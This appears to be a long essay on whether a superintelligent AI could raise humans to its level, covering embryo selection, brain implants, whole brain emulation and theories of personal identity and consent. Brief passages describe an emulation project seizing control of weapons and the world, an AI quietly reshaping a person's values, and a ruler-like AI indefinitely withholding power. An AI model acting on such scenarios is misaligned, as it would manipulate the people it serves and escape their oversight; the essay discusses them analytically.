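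Scientists might be able to select embryos over several generations in a fraction of the time a child takes to mature. Shulman described the method, *Iterated embryo selection*, in 2009. A laboratory would choose the embryos with the best scores, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat the process. In theory, this could raise a trait by several standard deviations. The main obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. MIRI's *New Paper*, a summary from the institute where Shulman first described the idea, says that this technology had been progressing rapidly.

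TsviBT's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* roughly estimates the possible gain. A genetic score that explains a ninth of the variation in IQ has a correlation of one third with it, so raising the score by 10 standard deviations should raise IQ by 10 × ⅓ × 15, or 50 points. This assumes that the variants' effects keep adding up far beyond the range seen in the people whose DNA was used to build the score, which nobody has tested.

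TsviBT wants to go further and create many people whose ability is 7 standard deviations above average, which would occur by chance in about one person in a trillion. These people would work on solving the philosophical problems of building a safe AI before anyone built one. The main bottleneck is that scientists do not fully understand which pattern of chemical marks an embryo needs on its DNA, or how to produce that pattern. These marks control which genes are active.

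Gene editing would change chosen variants directly. Parents with a single embryo could use it, and losing one edited embryo would matter less, because the others would have similar changes. But each variant affects intelligence so little that a large gain would require a great many edits. Anomaly, of the embryo-testing company Herasight, says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many places at once "may be quite a few years away".

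None of these methods would make anyone now alive more capable. A woman who asks an AI to help her understand its plans would not understand them any better if it offered her a cleverer grandchild. Embryo selection may not even count as cognitive uplift for the child, because it changes which child is born rather than making a given child more capable. Editing an embryo's genes might count, but the embryo cannot ask for it. An AI that offered only these methods would be raising more capable successors to the people in its care instead of helping those people grow.

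### Treating adult brains

Adults could benefit from gene editing if a treatment reached enough of their brain cells. TsviBT optimistically estimates the gain at no more than 2 or 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. That would put an average person above at least 97% of people, but the same edits might achieve much more in an embryo. By adulthood, many of the relevant genes are no longer active and some periods of easy learning have passed. The treatment would also miss many cells, and the editing tools can damage DNA.

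Surgeons might also enlarge the brain by adding neurons grown in a laboratory. The *Overview* suggests adding at least 100 million, which is only about 0.1 per cent of the neurons a person already has. Nobody yet knows how to grow good ones, and they would still have to form useful connections. The number of neurons may also not be what limits thought. White matter, the wiring that carries signals over long distances, takes up about a tenth of a rodent's brain but half of a human's, which suggests that communication between regions matters a great deal.

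It is hard to say how much closer any of these gains would bring a person to parity, because an IQ score, like a chess rating, only compares people with one another.

### Brain implants

A brain-computer interface uses electrodes to read signals from neurons, and sometimes to send signals back. Most trials have involved people who cannot move or speak. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that a woman with motor neurone disease could produce 62 words a minute through implants that read her attempts to speak. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute. The software, which had a vocabulary of 125,000 words, got nearly a quarter of the words wrong.

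For someone who has lost her speech, this is an enormous gain, but a healthy person would communicate more slowly with the implant than without it. Even with a faster implant, engineers would not know how to improve a healthy person's thinking. The woman's brain already produced the signals for speech. The implant turned them into words on a screen, and engineers could compare those words with the ones she was trying to say. To make a healthy person better at philosophy, they would have to send something useful into her brain, and no existing signal shows them what that should be. TsviBT similarly argues that nobody knows how to write a program whose output would help neurons think.

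TsviBT is more hopeful about using electrodes to connect distant parts of one brain, because neurons on both sides could learn to use the link. The link would probably need more than a million connections, while current implants provide fewer than 10,000. If that number doubled every five years, reaching a million would take at least 33 years. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record, so implanting a million of them would do serious harm.

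Connecting two people's brains might need far fewer electrodes. The two people could exchange thoughts faster than by talking, but TsviBT doubts that this would make them much better at hard problems. Someone who could solve a problem only while connected would be borrowing the other person's ability, as Nakamura borrowed Rybka's.

### Why brains may resist improvement

All these proposals face an evolutionary objection. If a simple change could make people much more intelligent without drawbacks, it would probably have evolved already. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, concluded that any simple, major enhancement of human intelligence must be a net evolutionary disadvantage. For example, giving more neurons to one ability might take them away from others.

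In a 2009 essay Yudkowsky added that each part of the brain has evolved to work with the other parts as they are. His example was Williams syndrome, in which people are unusually sociable and talkative but have trouble with tasks involving shapes. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggested that in these people the back of the brain is smaller than usual while the front is spared, so signals from the front dominate. If that is right, enlarging the front of a healthy brain might also upset the balance. Yudkowsky thought each additional change would be riskier, because the brain would already be farther from the conditions it evolved for. Someone who kept enhancing herself might go mad, or her goals might shift so slowly that she never noticed.

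The example is open to question. People with Williams syndrome may be good with words because they practise the one thing they find easy. Closer study also shows that they make grammatical mistakes that a casual listener misses.

Evolution also favored whatever helped people have surviving children in conditions that no longer exist. A brain that needed more food could be fatal during a famine but is only a small disadvantage where food is plentiful. Babies' heads had to fit through the birth canal, but surgeons can now deliver babies by Caesarean section. Yudkowsky himself made this kind of reply in 1996. He argued that what is bad for our genes need not be bad for us, and that designers could combine changes that would each be harmful alone, which would take evolution ages. He thought people could get around the law, but only deliberately.

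Embryo selection largely avoids the objection, because it chooses among combinations of genes the parents could have passed on anyway. Very intelligent people already exist, and most of them are sane. The objection is more serious for someone 7 standard deviations above average in intelligence, since probably nobody like that has ever lived. It is also serious for implants and transplanted neurons, which have never undergone natural selection.

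Yudkowsky's warning was mainly about people who enhance themselves without fully understanding what they are doing. He thought a superintelligence could change one part of a brain, adjust everything that depended on it, and find a gradual path that kept the person sane. If so, the fragility of the brain would be a poor reason for an AI to refuse to help, because people would be in far more danger if they tried to change their brains on their own.

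## Growth by brain emulation

Gene editing and implants would leave a person with a biological brain, which works at a fixed speed and is dangerous to alter. Whole brain emulation would put her mind on a computer. Nobody has convincingly done this even for a worm. But an emulated person could in principle think faster, make copies of herself and benefit from every improvement in computers, which makes emulation the most promising way for humans to match a superintelligence's abilities.

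### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

To emulate a brain, scientists would first scan it. With present methods, they preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to one another, and people correct its mistakes. Programmers turn this map into a model by writing equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs. A computer then runs the equations, along with a simulated body and surroundings.

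Emulating a brain doesn't require understanding how it produces thoughts, just as someone can accurately copy a letter in a language she cannot read. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, thought it would be enough to know the brain's parts and how they affect one another. This avoids the problem with implants, where engineers would have to know which signals make a healthy person think better. But engineers emulating a brain would still need enough theory to know which details of its parts matter.

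An emulation has to reproduce what happens inside the brain as well as how the person behaves. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on a woman's diary. The model might imitate her style and opinions very well, but if a friend asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would remember the event if and only if she did.

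### How much detail a model needs

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, ranging from general descriptions of how the mind processes information to the quantum interactions of molecules. A level 4 model includes which neurons connect and when each one fires. Level 5 adds the electrical currents that make a neuron fire, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most experts expected one of these three levels to be enough. Two thought the first emulations might also have to track proteins and how they are arranged in the cell.

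Whole brain emulation depends on being able to ignore details below some level. A programmer can emulate an old computer by reproducing the bits in its memory, without tracking every electron, because small movements of electrons do not change the bits. Brains may have a similar cut-off, perhaps at the synapse. If instead tiny molecular events regularly change what people think and do, emulation is probably infeasible.

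### What scientists have mapped

In 2024 scientists published the complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In 2025 another project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The cube has nearly as many neurons as the fly's whole brain, but people have checked only a small fraction of those neurons, and many of their connections lead out of the cube.

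| Brain | Neurons | Largest map showing individual synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | The whole nervous system, about ten times |
| Fruit fly | 139,000 | The whole brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain |

Recording a living brain is harder than mapping a dead one, because researchers can take their time imaging preserved tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has simultaneously recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually. The closest attempts covered about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's nervous system. Most such recordings are too slow to catch every signal.

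Modellers need these recordings because a wiring diagram shows where signals can go but leaves out much of what happens to them. Electron microscope images reveal little about which neurotransmitter a neuron releases, which receptors detect it, or how easily the next neuron fires. They also leave out the hormones and other chemicals that can change how a whole circuit behaves. For example, a hungry fly and a full one may have nearly the same wiring but respond differently to sugar. A single scan also can't show how synapses change as an animal learns, and an emulated person would need to learn in order to grow.

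### The fly that a company said it had uploaded

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to clean itself and then ate. Eon's co-founder, quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, called this the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". According to Carboncopies, an organization that promotes brain emulation research, Eon's chief executive then seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

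Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The team connected a published model of the fly's brain to a published model of its body. The brain model uses the fly connectome and treats each neuron as a simple unit that fires when its combined input reaches a threshold. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals between brain and body. When virtual dust lands on the antennae, for example, it activates touch neurons, and the activity spreads through the connectome to neurons that make real flies groom themselves.

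But the brain model does not control the legs directly. Eon used only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. Separate programs, which the team had trained to imitate real flies, turned those commands into steps. The team chose by hand how strongly each command affected the body. What the fly saw had little effect on what it did, and the model largely left out hunger, hormones and learning.

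*The digital sphinx*, a paper from the University of Washington, shows how little a walking fly proves. The researchers connected a model of a worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body and trained another network to translate between them. The fly walked, even though worms have no legs. The paper's reviewers accepted its criticism of Eon but wanted more tests. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the worm's wiring may have supplied a useful rhythm. The researchers had not checked whether a randomly connected network would work as well. Eon also chose the links between its brain model and the fly body by hand instead of training them, so the experiment does not show that Eon's brain model contributed nothing.

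Activity inside the model would be better evidence than impressive behaviour, which is much easier to produce. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks whether Eon's fly had the pattern of brain activity that tracks which way a real fly is facing. Pinheiro (2026), in *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft*, reports that programmers soon put versions of the fly's brain into video games and trading bots, and he agrees that this is not mind uploading. The trading bots' behaviour cannot be compared with that of real flies, which do not trade shares.

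### From a fly to a person

The largest complete connectome grew from the worm's 302 neurons in 1986 to the fly's 139,000 in 2024, doubling about every 4.3 years. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, which is roughly 19 more doublings. At that rate, scientists would finish a human connectome around 2107.

Two dates are weak evidence of a trend, and the next step may be much faster. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that checking the tracing alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, says he thinks newer methods could map it in about five years for $100 million. Scientists can now swell brain tissue enough for light microscopes to show its connections. They can also mark each neuron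 with its own color and use AI for most of the checking.

His estimate for the mouse works out at about $1.40 per neuron. A human connectome would cost about $120 billion at that price, or $8.6 trillion at the $100 per neuron of recent zebrafish projects. The images would take up at least 2 zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives, though compression might reduce this about a hundredfold.

The emulation would also need an enormous computer. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model of a mouse brain needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. If human neurons need the same, emulating one person would take 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 of the advanced AI chips they use for comparison.

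Schons expects human emulation within the next few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* makes the same forecast. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that faithful models of brains with fewer than a million neurons may be possible within the decade. These forecasts are not independent, because an Allen Institute scientist and Philip Shiu, who works for Eon, both helped write the report. Outside this group, many fly neuroscientists had thought that uploading even a fly was probably decades away.

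### Speed, copies and backups

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an online debate from 2008 that covers what emulations might do once they existed. Robin Hanson, an economist, has written about emulation since the 1990s. Carl Shulman contributed several of the main arguments.

An emulation's speed would depend on its computer. James Miller, another contributor, thought the first one might take ten seconds to do one second of human thinking. Shulman considered what would happen once emulations ran a thousand times faster than people. At that speed, an emulation would experience a year in less than nine hours and a 40-year career in about two weeks.

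Copying would also spare emulations years of education. One could study law, and her copies would all start work with her knowledge. Keeping a backup would make altering her brain less risky, because someone could restore the earlier version if a change failed, though the failed version might suffer in the meantime. Yudkowsky's worry that an enhanced person's goals might drift without her noticing would still apply. Shulman suggested letting earlier versions of an emulation test how learning or editing had changed the values of later ones, which no one can do with a living brain.

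### Fast thinking and better thinking

In the debate, Yudkowsky was unimpressed by the speed of emulations. He described them as "just people in silicon instead of carbon" and called Hanson's scenario "more of the same but faster". He expected emulated brains to be hard to improve without superhuman intelligence, and thought many emulations might slowly go insane in the same way.

How much speed helps depends on the problem. If someone can divide a task into steps and write down the results, running a thousand times faster lets her finish in a thousandth of the time. But if she has to try combinations of parts, and each additional part doubles the number of combinations, a thousandfold speed-up lets her handle only about ten more parts in the same time. A million copies running at that speed could handle only about thirty more than she could alone at ordinary speed. A mind that could see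 which combinations were worth trying might do better without any speed-up.

An emulation would also use much of its computing power to imitate cells, while an AI could use that power on the problem itself. If an emulated brain needed 1,000 times as much computing for the same thought, an AI with equal hardware could think 1,000 times as much. Hanson expected programmers to make emulations many times more efficient by removing unnecessary detail from the first versions. Yudkowsky doubted that they could improve efficiency that much without understanding how the brain works. He argued that anyone who understood it that well could also make the emulated people more intelligent. If he was right, emulation would make people as capable as an AI only after someone learned how to redesign a human mind.

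Shulman thought that speed and numbers might be enough to get past this problem. A million copies running a thousand times faster than people would do more than 80 million years of work in a month. He asked Hanson whether such a group could fail to build a superhuman AI. Perhaps it could not fail, but building a superintelligence would not make any of the emulations its equal. They would face the same gap as everyone else unless the AI helped them close it.

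### Who would control the first emulations

Hanson expected competition to keep any one group from taking control. In his scenario, dozens of groups start emulation projects once a 1 per cent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. Information leaks between them, so the leader is probably no more than a year ahead. Once emulations become cheaper than human workers, companies sell them or rent them out, and the leading project earns trillions without taking over the world.

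Shulman thought the first project might keep its emulations for itself. Once running a copy of its best engineer costs less than hiring another engineer, the project can use almost all its computers to improve its own software. He modelled this with a simple formula:

research done per year = h × e

Here h is the amount of hardware and e is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Research raises e by reducing the hardware each emulation needs. If e is proportional to all the research done so far, it doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware makes those intervals ten times shorter. A project whose efficiency doubled every ten months could then double it every month after a government gave it enough data centres. If improvements became harder to find, growth would slow.

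Shulman also imagined a state scanning only experts it trusted, testing the copies' loyalty and regularly restoring them from saved versions. These emulations could control the state's weapons and eventually the rest of the world. Hanson replied that even twins fight and people with a shared ideology split into factions, so copies might not cooperate for long. He also argued that a project would not be better at making emulations cheaply just because it made them first, since anyone with money could invest in research.

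So far the field looks more like Hanson's scenario, because Eon built its fly almost entirely from other people's published work. But companies and governments would have much stronger reasons for secrecy once emulations could do valuable work.

Even under competition, many emulated people might have very little standing. Shulman described a world in which owners copy the most productive workers until wages barely cover the cost of running them. In his example, millions of copies of a programmer named Alice are experts in one programming language. When a new language replaces it, copies of another worker, Bob, do the work more cheaply, and the Alices can no longer pay for their hardware. They could have no say in whether they continue to exist, even if they think far faster than any living human.

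### Before superintelligence or after it

If brain emulation came before superintelligence, trusted people could make many copies of themselves to help with its arrival. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on LessWrong, examines whether this hope is realistic. Human emulation is probably decades away, and companies are already trying to build superintelligence. Schons says he first studied emulation mainly because he hoped it would reduce the dangers of advanced AI, but the speed of AI development has made him less certain that it would. Emulation might still come first if AI progress slowed or governments held it back.

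If superintelligence came first, it could probably finish the research on brain emulation much sooner than humans would. The AI would then be giving emulation to people, and it might control the scanning, the model and the computers. Present scanning methods destroy the brain, so someone who accepted could not return to her old life if the copy was poor. Whether the copy would be her is a separate question.

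She would also have trouble checking the AI's work. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a test in which people who knew her try to tell the emulation from the original. But an AI that had read all her messages might produce an imitation good enough to fool them. Before the scan, she could give a friend sealed answers to questions about events she had never mentioned to anyone. Correct answers would be good evidence that the emulation had her memories, but they would not show whether the AI had changed her values.

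Whoever controlled the hardware could slow down, copy or switch off even a perfect emulation. An AI that wanted people to have independence as well as equal ability could let them own the computers and run the scanners themselves. It could also publish its methods so human scientists could test them on mice before anyone volunteered.

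## Whether the enhanced person is still the same person

Helping a woman grow benefits her only if she still exists afterward. If an AI's implants or scanners replaced her with someone more capable, the woman who asked for help would have gained nothing. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a person to survive a change, so the same enhancement can count as growth on one theory and death on another.

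### What survival might require

On a biological view, a person survives as long as her brain or living body does. She could lose most of her memories and still exist, but she could not move to a computer. On a psychological view, she survives only if her memories, aims and traits continue, and what they run on matters much less. Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, adds two older positions. If a person is a soul, she survives as long as the soul stays with the enhanced body, though nobody knows how to check that. If the self is an illusion, as the Buddha taught, there was no self for enhancement to end.

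The psychological view faces a problem that the philosopher Thomas Reid raised in 1785. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer he captures an enemy flag, and he still remembers the flogging. As an old general he remembers capturing the flag but has completely forgotten the flogging. If shared memory makes people the same, then the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, so the boy must also be the general. But the view also implies that the boy is not the general, because the general doesn't remember the flogging.

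Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers a solution by distinguishing connectedness from continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an event or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity is an overlapping chain of such links, so the general is continuous with the boy despite remembering nothing about him.

Parfit also argued that these relations matter more than identity. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes the kind of case behind this claim, in which surgeons put the two halves of someone's brain into separate bodies and both halves go on working. The two people who wake up cannot both be the original, because they are two different people. But it would be odd to fear the operation as much as death, since if only one half had woken up, the original person would have seemed to survive. Parfit concluded that people have reason to want a later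 person to continue their mental life in this way, whether or not that person is strictly identical to them.

*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* turns this conclusion against people who hope to become far more than human and who say that change is possible because a person is only a pattern of memories and traits. If Parfit is right, anyone who holds this view should also stop believing that personal survival is what matters, and then needs some other reason for wanting to be the one who is transformed. A scientist might have such a reason, because she could want someone with her memories and aims to finish her work and care little whether that person counts as her.

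Jeff McMahan argues that a person's identity depends on her brain, while her interest in her future depends on her psychological connections to it. That interest can therefore weaken even though she still exists.

### Ten enhancements

Suppose that a woman accepts ten enhancements over fifty years, and each preserves 90 per cent of the memories, aims and traits she has at the time. The share of her original mind that survives all ten is

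0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or about 35 per cent. She falls below half at the seventh.

This assumes that each enhancement removes a random tenth. Suppose her mind has 1,000 features and each enhancement replaces 100 of them. If every enhancement after the first replaced only what the previous one had added, 900 of the original features would survive. If each replaced a different 100 of the originals, none would be left after ten enhancements. An AI trying to preserve her would have to keep track of which features she was losing. Some features also matter far more than others. She could forget the names of all her teachers and be much the same person, but losing her love for her daughter would be a disaster.

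On the biological view, she survives all ten enhancements if her brain does, even when no original feature remains. Parfit's continuity also holds throughout, because each version of her shares nine tenths of its features with the next. But connectedness has dropped to about a third by the end. If the strength of her interest in her future falls in proportion, which simplifies McMahan's account, a benefit at the end would have to be nearly three times as large as one today to give her as strong a reason to want it.

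But she would also have changed without enhancements. If fifty years of ordinary life would have left her with half her original features, the fair comparison is between keeping 35 per cent and keeping 50 per cent. The enhanced life would then have to be only about 1.4 times as good as the ordinary one to be worth choosing.

### A child who becomes an adult

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) challenges the view that great enhancement would destroy the person by pointing to how much most people change between the ages of five and fifty-five. If a standard for remaining the same person lets a child survive into adulthood, it should also allow equally large changes later. If the standard is so strict that the child does not survive, then failing to meet it cannot be very bad, because nobody thinks it is bad for children to grow up.

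The argument is persuasive about whether a person would survive enhancement, but an adult's position differs from a child's in other ways. A five-year-old has few long-term commitments to lose, whereas an adult may have a marriage, a religion or a half-finished book. The child also cannot stay as she is, because without an adult mind she would still age and would need care all her life. An adult who refuses enhancement can continue a life she already values. These differences make an adult's agreement to enhancement matter much more than a child's agreement to growing up.

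### Bostrom and Agar

Bostrom calls a person posthuman if her health, thinking or emotional capacity greatly exceeds anything a human can now reach without new technology. Anyone who matched a superintelligence in ability would be posthuman in this sense. Bostrom argues that a posthuman life could be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive.

The second claim does not follow from the first. An ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, might agree that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his. But turning Bloggs into Haydn would wipe out his memories, goals and personality, so it would do him no good. Bostrom thinks enhancement could be different, and that the case for survival is strongest under these conditions:

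- The change adds or strengthens abilities without sacrificing old ones, and she can still use the old ones.
- It happens gradually, and she freely and competently chooses every step.
- She keeps her memories, many of her basic desires and many of her relationships.
- The change makes sense as part of her life story.

He does not require all of them, since people who emigrate or convert to a new religion may also fail some.

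Bostrom's own example of a good transformation is hard to reconcile with the condition about relationships. While the person's abilities are still within the human range, she stops spending weekends in the pub with old friends who talk about football and finds new friends for more serious conversation. By her 170th birthday, she speaks a language for thoughts that unenhanced people cannot have. An AI trying to preserve her friendships might have to offer to enhance her friends too, and some would refuse.

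The philosopher Nicholas Agar draws the opposite conclusion in *Humanity's End* (2010). In his own summary, *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010), he rejects raising human abilities far beyond what is currently possible but accepts smaller improvements. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, explains that Agar relies on "species relativism", the view that experiences which members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. On this view, posthumans might be delighted with their lives, but humans would still have good reason, by human standards, not to join them. Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) points out that Agar leaves some premises unstated, including that people should promote or honour the values they have.

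Bostrom expects posthumans to go on enjoying things like chess and physics, and Agar asks what evidence there is for this. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, thinks Agar is right, because humans are close relatives of chimpanzees but few of us enjoy picking lice out of one another's hair. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because no human remembers being a chimpanzee. An enhanced woman who had loved chess for forty years would remember why, and she could have asked for an enhancement that preserved her love of it.

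Blackford objects that the wish to exceed human limits may itself be a human value. People already want longer lives and better minds, and they disagree about much else, so it is hard to find shared values that would require everyone to stay human. Agar accepts that people want these things but worries that pursuing them would make people lose other things they value. He thinks supporters of radical enhancement should have to show that people can avoid this loss. If he is right, an AI could still teach people enough to check many of its decisions, but it should not help them match its ability.

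Agar's best example is more about values than species. *Truly Human Enhancement*, a review of his 2014 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes his use of the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people while they sleep. In his version, the victims keep all their personal memories but have the aliens' values. If memory were the only test, they would have survived perfectly. An AI with its own purposes could similarly give a woman a far better memory and sharper reasoning while making her want whatever it wanted.

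### Schneider's warning

Susan Schneider's *Artificial You* (2019) imagines a shop called the Center for Mind Design. According to the Library of Congress (2025), its products include "Human Calculator" for mathematical genius and "Hive Mind" for experiencing the thoughts of loved ones. In an excerpt in Nautilus, Schneider warns that people who enhance themselves might end their lives without knowing it. Microchips may be unable to support consciousness, so replacing the wrong part of a brain could leave a body that talks and works but feels nothing. Even if the chips did support consciousness, too many changes might turn the customer into a different person.

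Schneider's 2008 paper identifies the hard cases for people who hold the psychological view. Erasing someone's childhood memories would clearly remove something essential, while repairing her ageing cells clearly would not. But it is hard to say whether she would survive losing her memories of a past relationship, gaining a new sense such as echolocation, or getting a chip that enlarged her working memory. Becoming superintelligent would probably involve many such changes.

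Bostrom replies that technology should not have to meet a stricter standard than emigration or a change of career. This is a good reply to the worry about too many changes, since people survive upheavals in their beliefs and habits. It does not address the worry about consciousness, because changing careers does not replace part of the brain. Schneider's warning is therefore strongest against treatments that remove working brain tissue, and weakest against a device that a person can switch off.

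### Copying a mind

Uploading, or moving a mind to a computer by emulation, removes all of the brain tissue or leaves it behind. Chalmers first asks whether an upload would be conscious. He imagines tiny devices that replace a person's neurons one at a time, each responding to signals exactly as the old neuron did, so that her behaviour never changes. If her consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. If it faded, she might at some point see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that her colour vision was normal. Chalmers finds both outcomes very hard to believe and concludes that she would stay conscious. His argument assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does. People who think consciousness depends on living tissue may prefer to accept that hers would fade, strange as that is.

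An upload could be conscious and still be someone else, as an identical twin is. Chalmers distinguishes three methods and several theories of identity, including the theory that a person survives as whichever later being continues her most closely. Roughly, they give these results:

| Method | Biological view | Psychological view | Closest continuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying that destroys the brain | She dies | She survives | She survives |
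| Gradual replacement of neurons | She dies | She survives | She survives |
| A copy beside the living original | She is the original | Both have a claim | She is the original |

The psychological view runs into trouble when a copy exists alongside the original. Suppose a scan leaves Dave's brain intact and starts a digital copy, DigiDave. Most people would say the man with the brain is Dave and still owns his house. But if DigiDave is not Dave while that man lives, it is hard to see how destroying the man's brain could turn DigiDave into Dave. Schneider illustrates the problem with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays for a scan and expects to wake up in an android body. The android wakes up, but Jake climbs out of the scanner in his own body, still with the tumour.

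The closest-continuer theory avoids the problem, but it makes Dave's survival depend on whether somebody destroys his brain. Chalmers prefers Parfit's reply, that Dave survives as both, much as in the divided-brain case. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading could work only if a person were something abstract, like the text of a book, which can exist in any number of copies. He points out that the leading theories treat a person as one particular thing.

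Gradual replacement supports the opposite conclusion, that the person survives. If a circuit replaces 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month, he seems to survive the first month, and each later month is no different. After 100 months he is entirely digital and apparently still Dave. Engineers could also do the same thing in a day, a minute or a second, and it is hard to say at what speed the process would begin to kill him. Wiley and Koene (2015) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that gradual replacement is no safer for identity than scan-and-copy.

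Schneider's 2008 paper argues in reverse, starting from a complete copy. A copy made all at once is clearly not the original person, she says, and a fully replaced brain is just as new, so the psychological view has to name a percentage of replacement at which the person disappears. No percentage is plausible. But the brain's molecules are also replaced gradually in ordinary life, and few people think this kills anyone, so a gradual process may be different. A defender of this difference could say that the intermediate stages preserve the person, just as a ship can remain the same ship while its owners replace every plank.

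Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive destructive copying, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it. He would happily choose gradual replacement. He also cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. Of those surveyed, 38 per cent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 per cent towards calling it death. The experts were nowhere near a consensus, though these percentages are not the odds of surviving. An AI that cared for both people would make different offers to someone in Jake's position, who has little to lose by trying, and to a healthy woman of thirty, who might lose fifty years.

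If the AI scans a person harmlessly and enhances only a copy of her, she faces no risk, but she may also gain nothing. If she wanted to understand the AI's plans, she still cannot follow them. On Parfit's view she might have reason to be pleased for the copy, but the AI has not given her what she asked for.

### Agreeing to an unknown mind

Even if someone were certain to survive enhancement, they might not be able to give informed consent to it. The philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns choices that teach people something they could not learn any other way and change the standards they use to judge the result. In a passage that Blackford quotes, Paul asks which should count: "Your preferences now, or your preferences after the experience?"

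Suppose an AI offers the woman a mind that can consider a hundred interacting parts of a plan at once. She can read about this ability, but she cannot know what it is like to think that way, or whether she will still care about the choir she sings in. The AI might truthfully predict that she will be glad she accepted, but her later approval would not show that the change had been good for her. The victims in Agar's version of *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* would also be glad they had been changed.

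Blackford replies that people make such choices all the time, when they have children or train as doctors, and they generally welcome some change in their own values. They can also observe parents and doctors before deciding. Nobody has yet gone through radical enhancement, so he compares the first volunteers to a young traveller who sets off with no definite plan in order to find herself. Later volunteers could question earlier ones, and would learn more by also talking to an earlier volunteer's husband or old friends, who could say whether she still laughed at the same things and kept her promises.

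A person could give informed consent to one modest change if she knew which memories it put at risk, what had happened to earlier volunteers and how to stop. She would understand far less about the tenth change in a series, because the mind making that choice would exist only after the first nine changes.

### What an honest offer would include

Enhancing a person in many small steps can change her as much as a few large ones would. About 105 enhancements that each preserve 99 per cent of her mind would leave the same 35 per cent as ten that each preserve 90 per cent. Small steps give her more chances to stop, but each new version of her might approve the next change even if her original self would have been horrified by the final result. Before starting, she could therefore write down what she never wants to lose, and at every stage the AI should compare her with that description as well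 as with her previous self.

She would also need pauses between changes, long enough to live with each one among people who knew her before. Blackford favours reaching radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, reassessing and deciding again along the way. Yudkowsky's "eudaimonic rate" would similarly limit enhancement to a pace that keeps life good.

Reversal is easiest early on. She would lose little if a week-old memory chip were switched off, but undoing ten years of enhancement might erase ten years of friendships and ideas, which could be as great a loss as the one it was meant to repair. The enhanced woman might also refuse to go back, even if her earlier self had left instructions to reverse the process. If the AI respects competent adults as Darwall recommends, it has to give her refusal great weight, even though the enhancement may have caused it. To make the offer honestly,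 the AI would tell her this at the start and let her decide, while she is still unenhanced, how much authority her instructions should have and who should judge whether something has gone wrong.

She must also be free to say no. In an interview with Horgan, *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, Schneider says enhancement "should be truly optional" and worries about a vast intellectual gulf between people who have it and people who do not. She would not have a real choice if refusing meant losing her home, her medical care or her vote. She should be able to stop after the third enhancement and keep what she has gained, and to ask for the fourth twenty years later if she changes her mind.

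## When delay or refusal is justified

An adult may understand and want an enhancement that would also affect other people. If it enabled her to design a weapon, her neighbours would share the risk without having agreed to it. An AI that cared about them too might have good reason to make her wait. But a ruler who never intends to share power can also tell people that they are not ready yet, and they may find it hard to know whether their ruler ever intends to share it.

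### Weapons and unsafe AI

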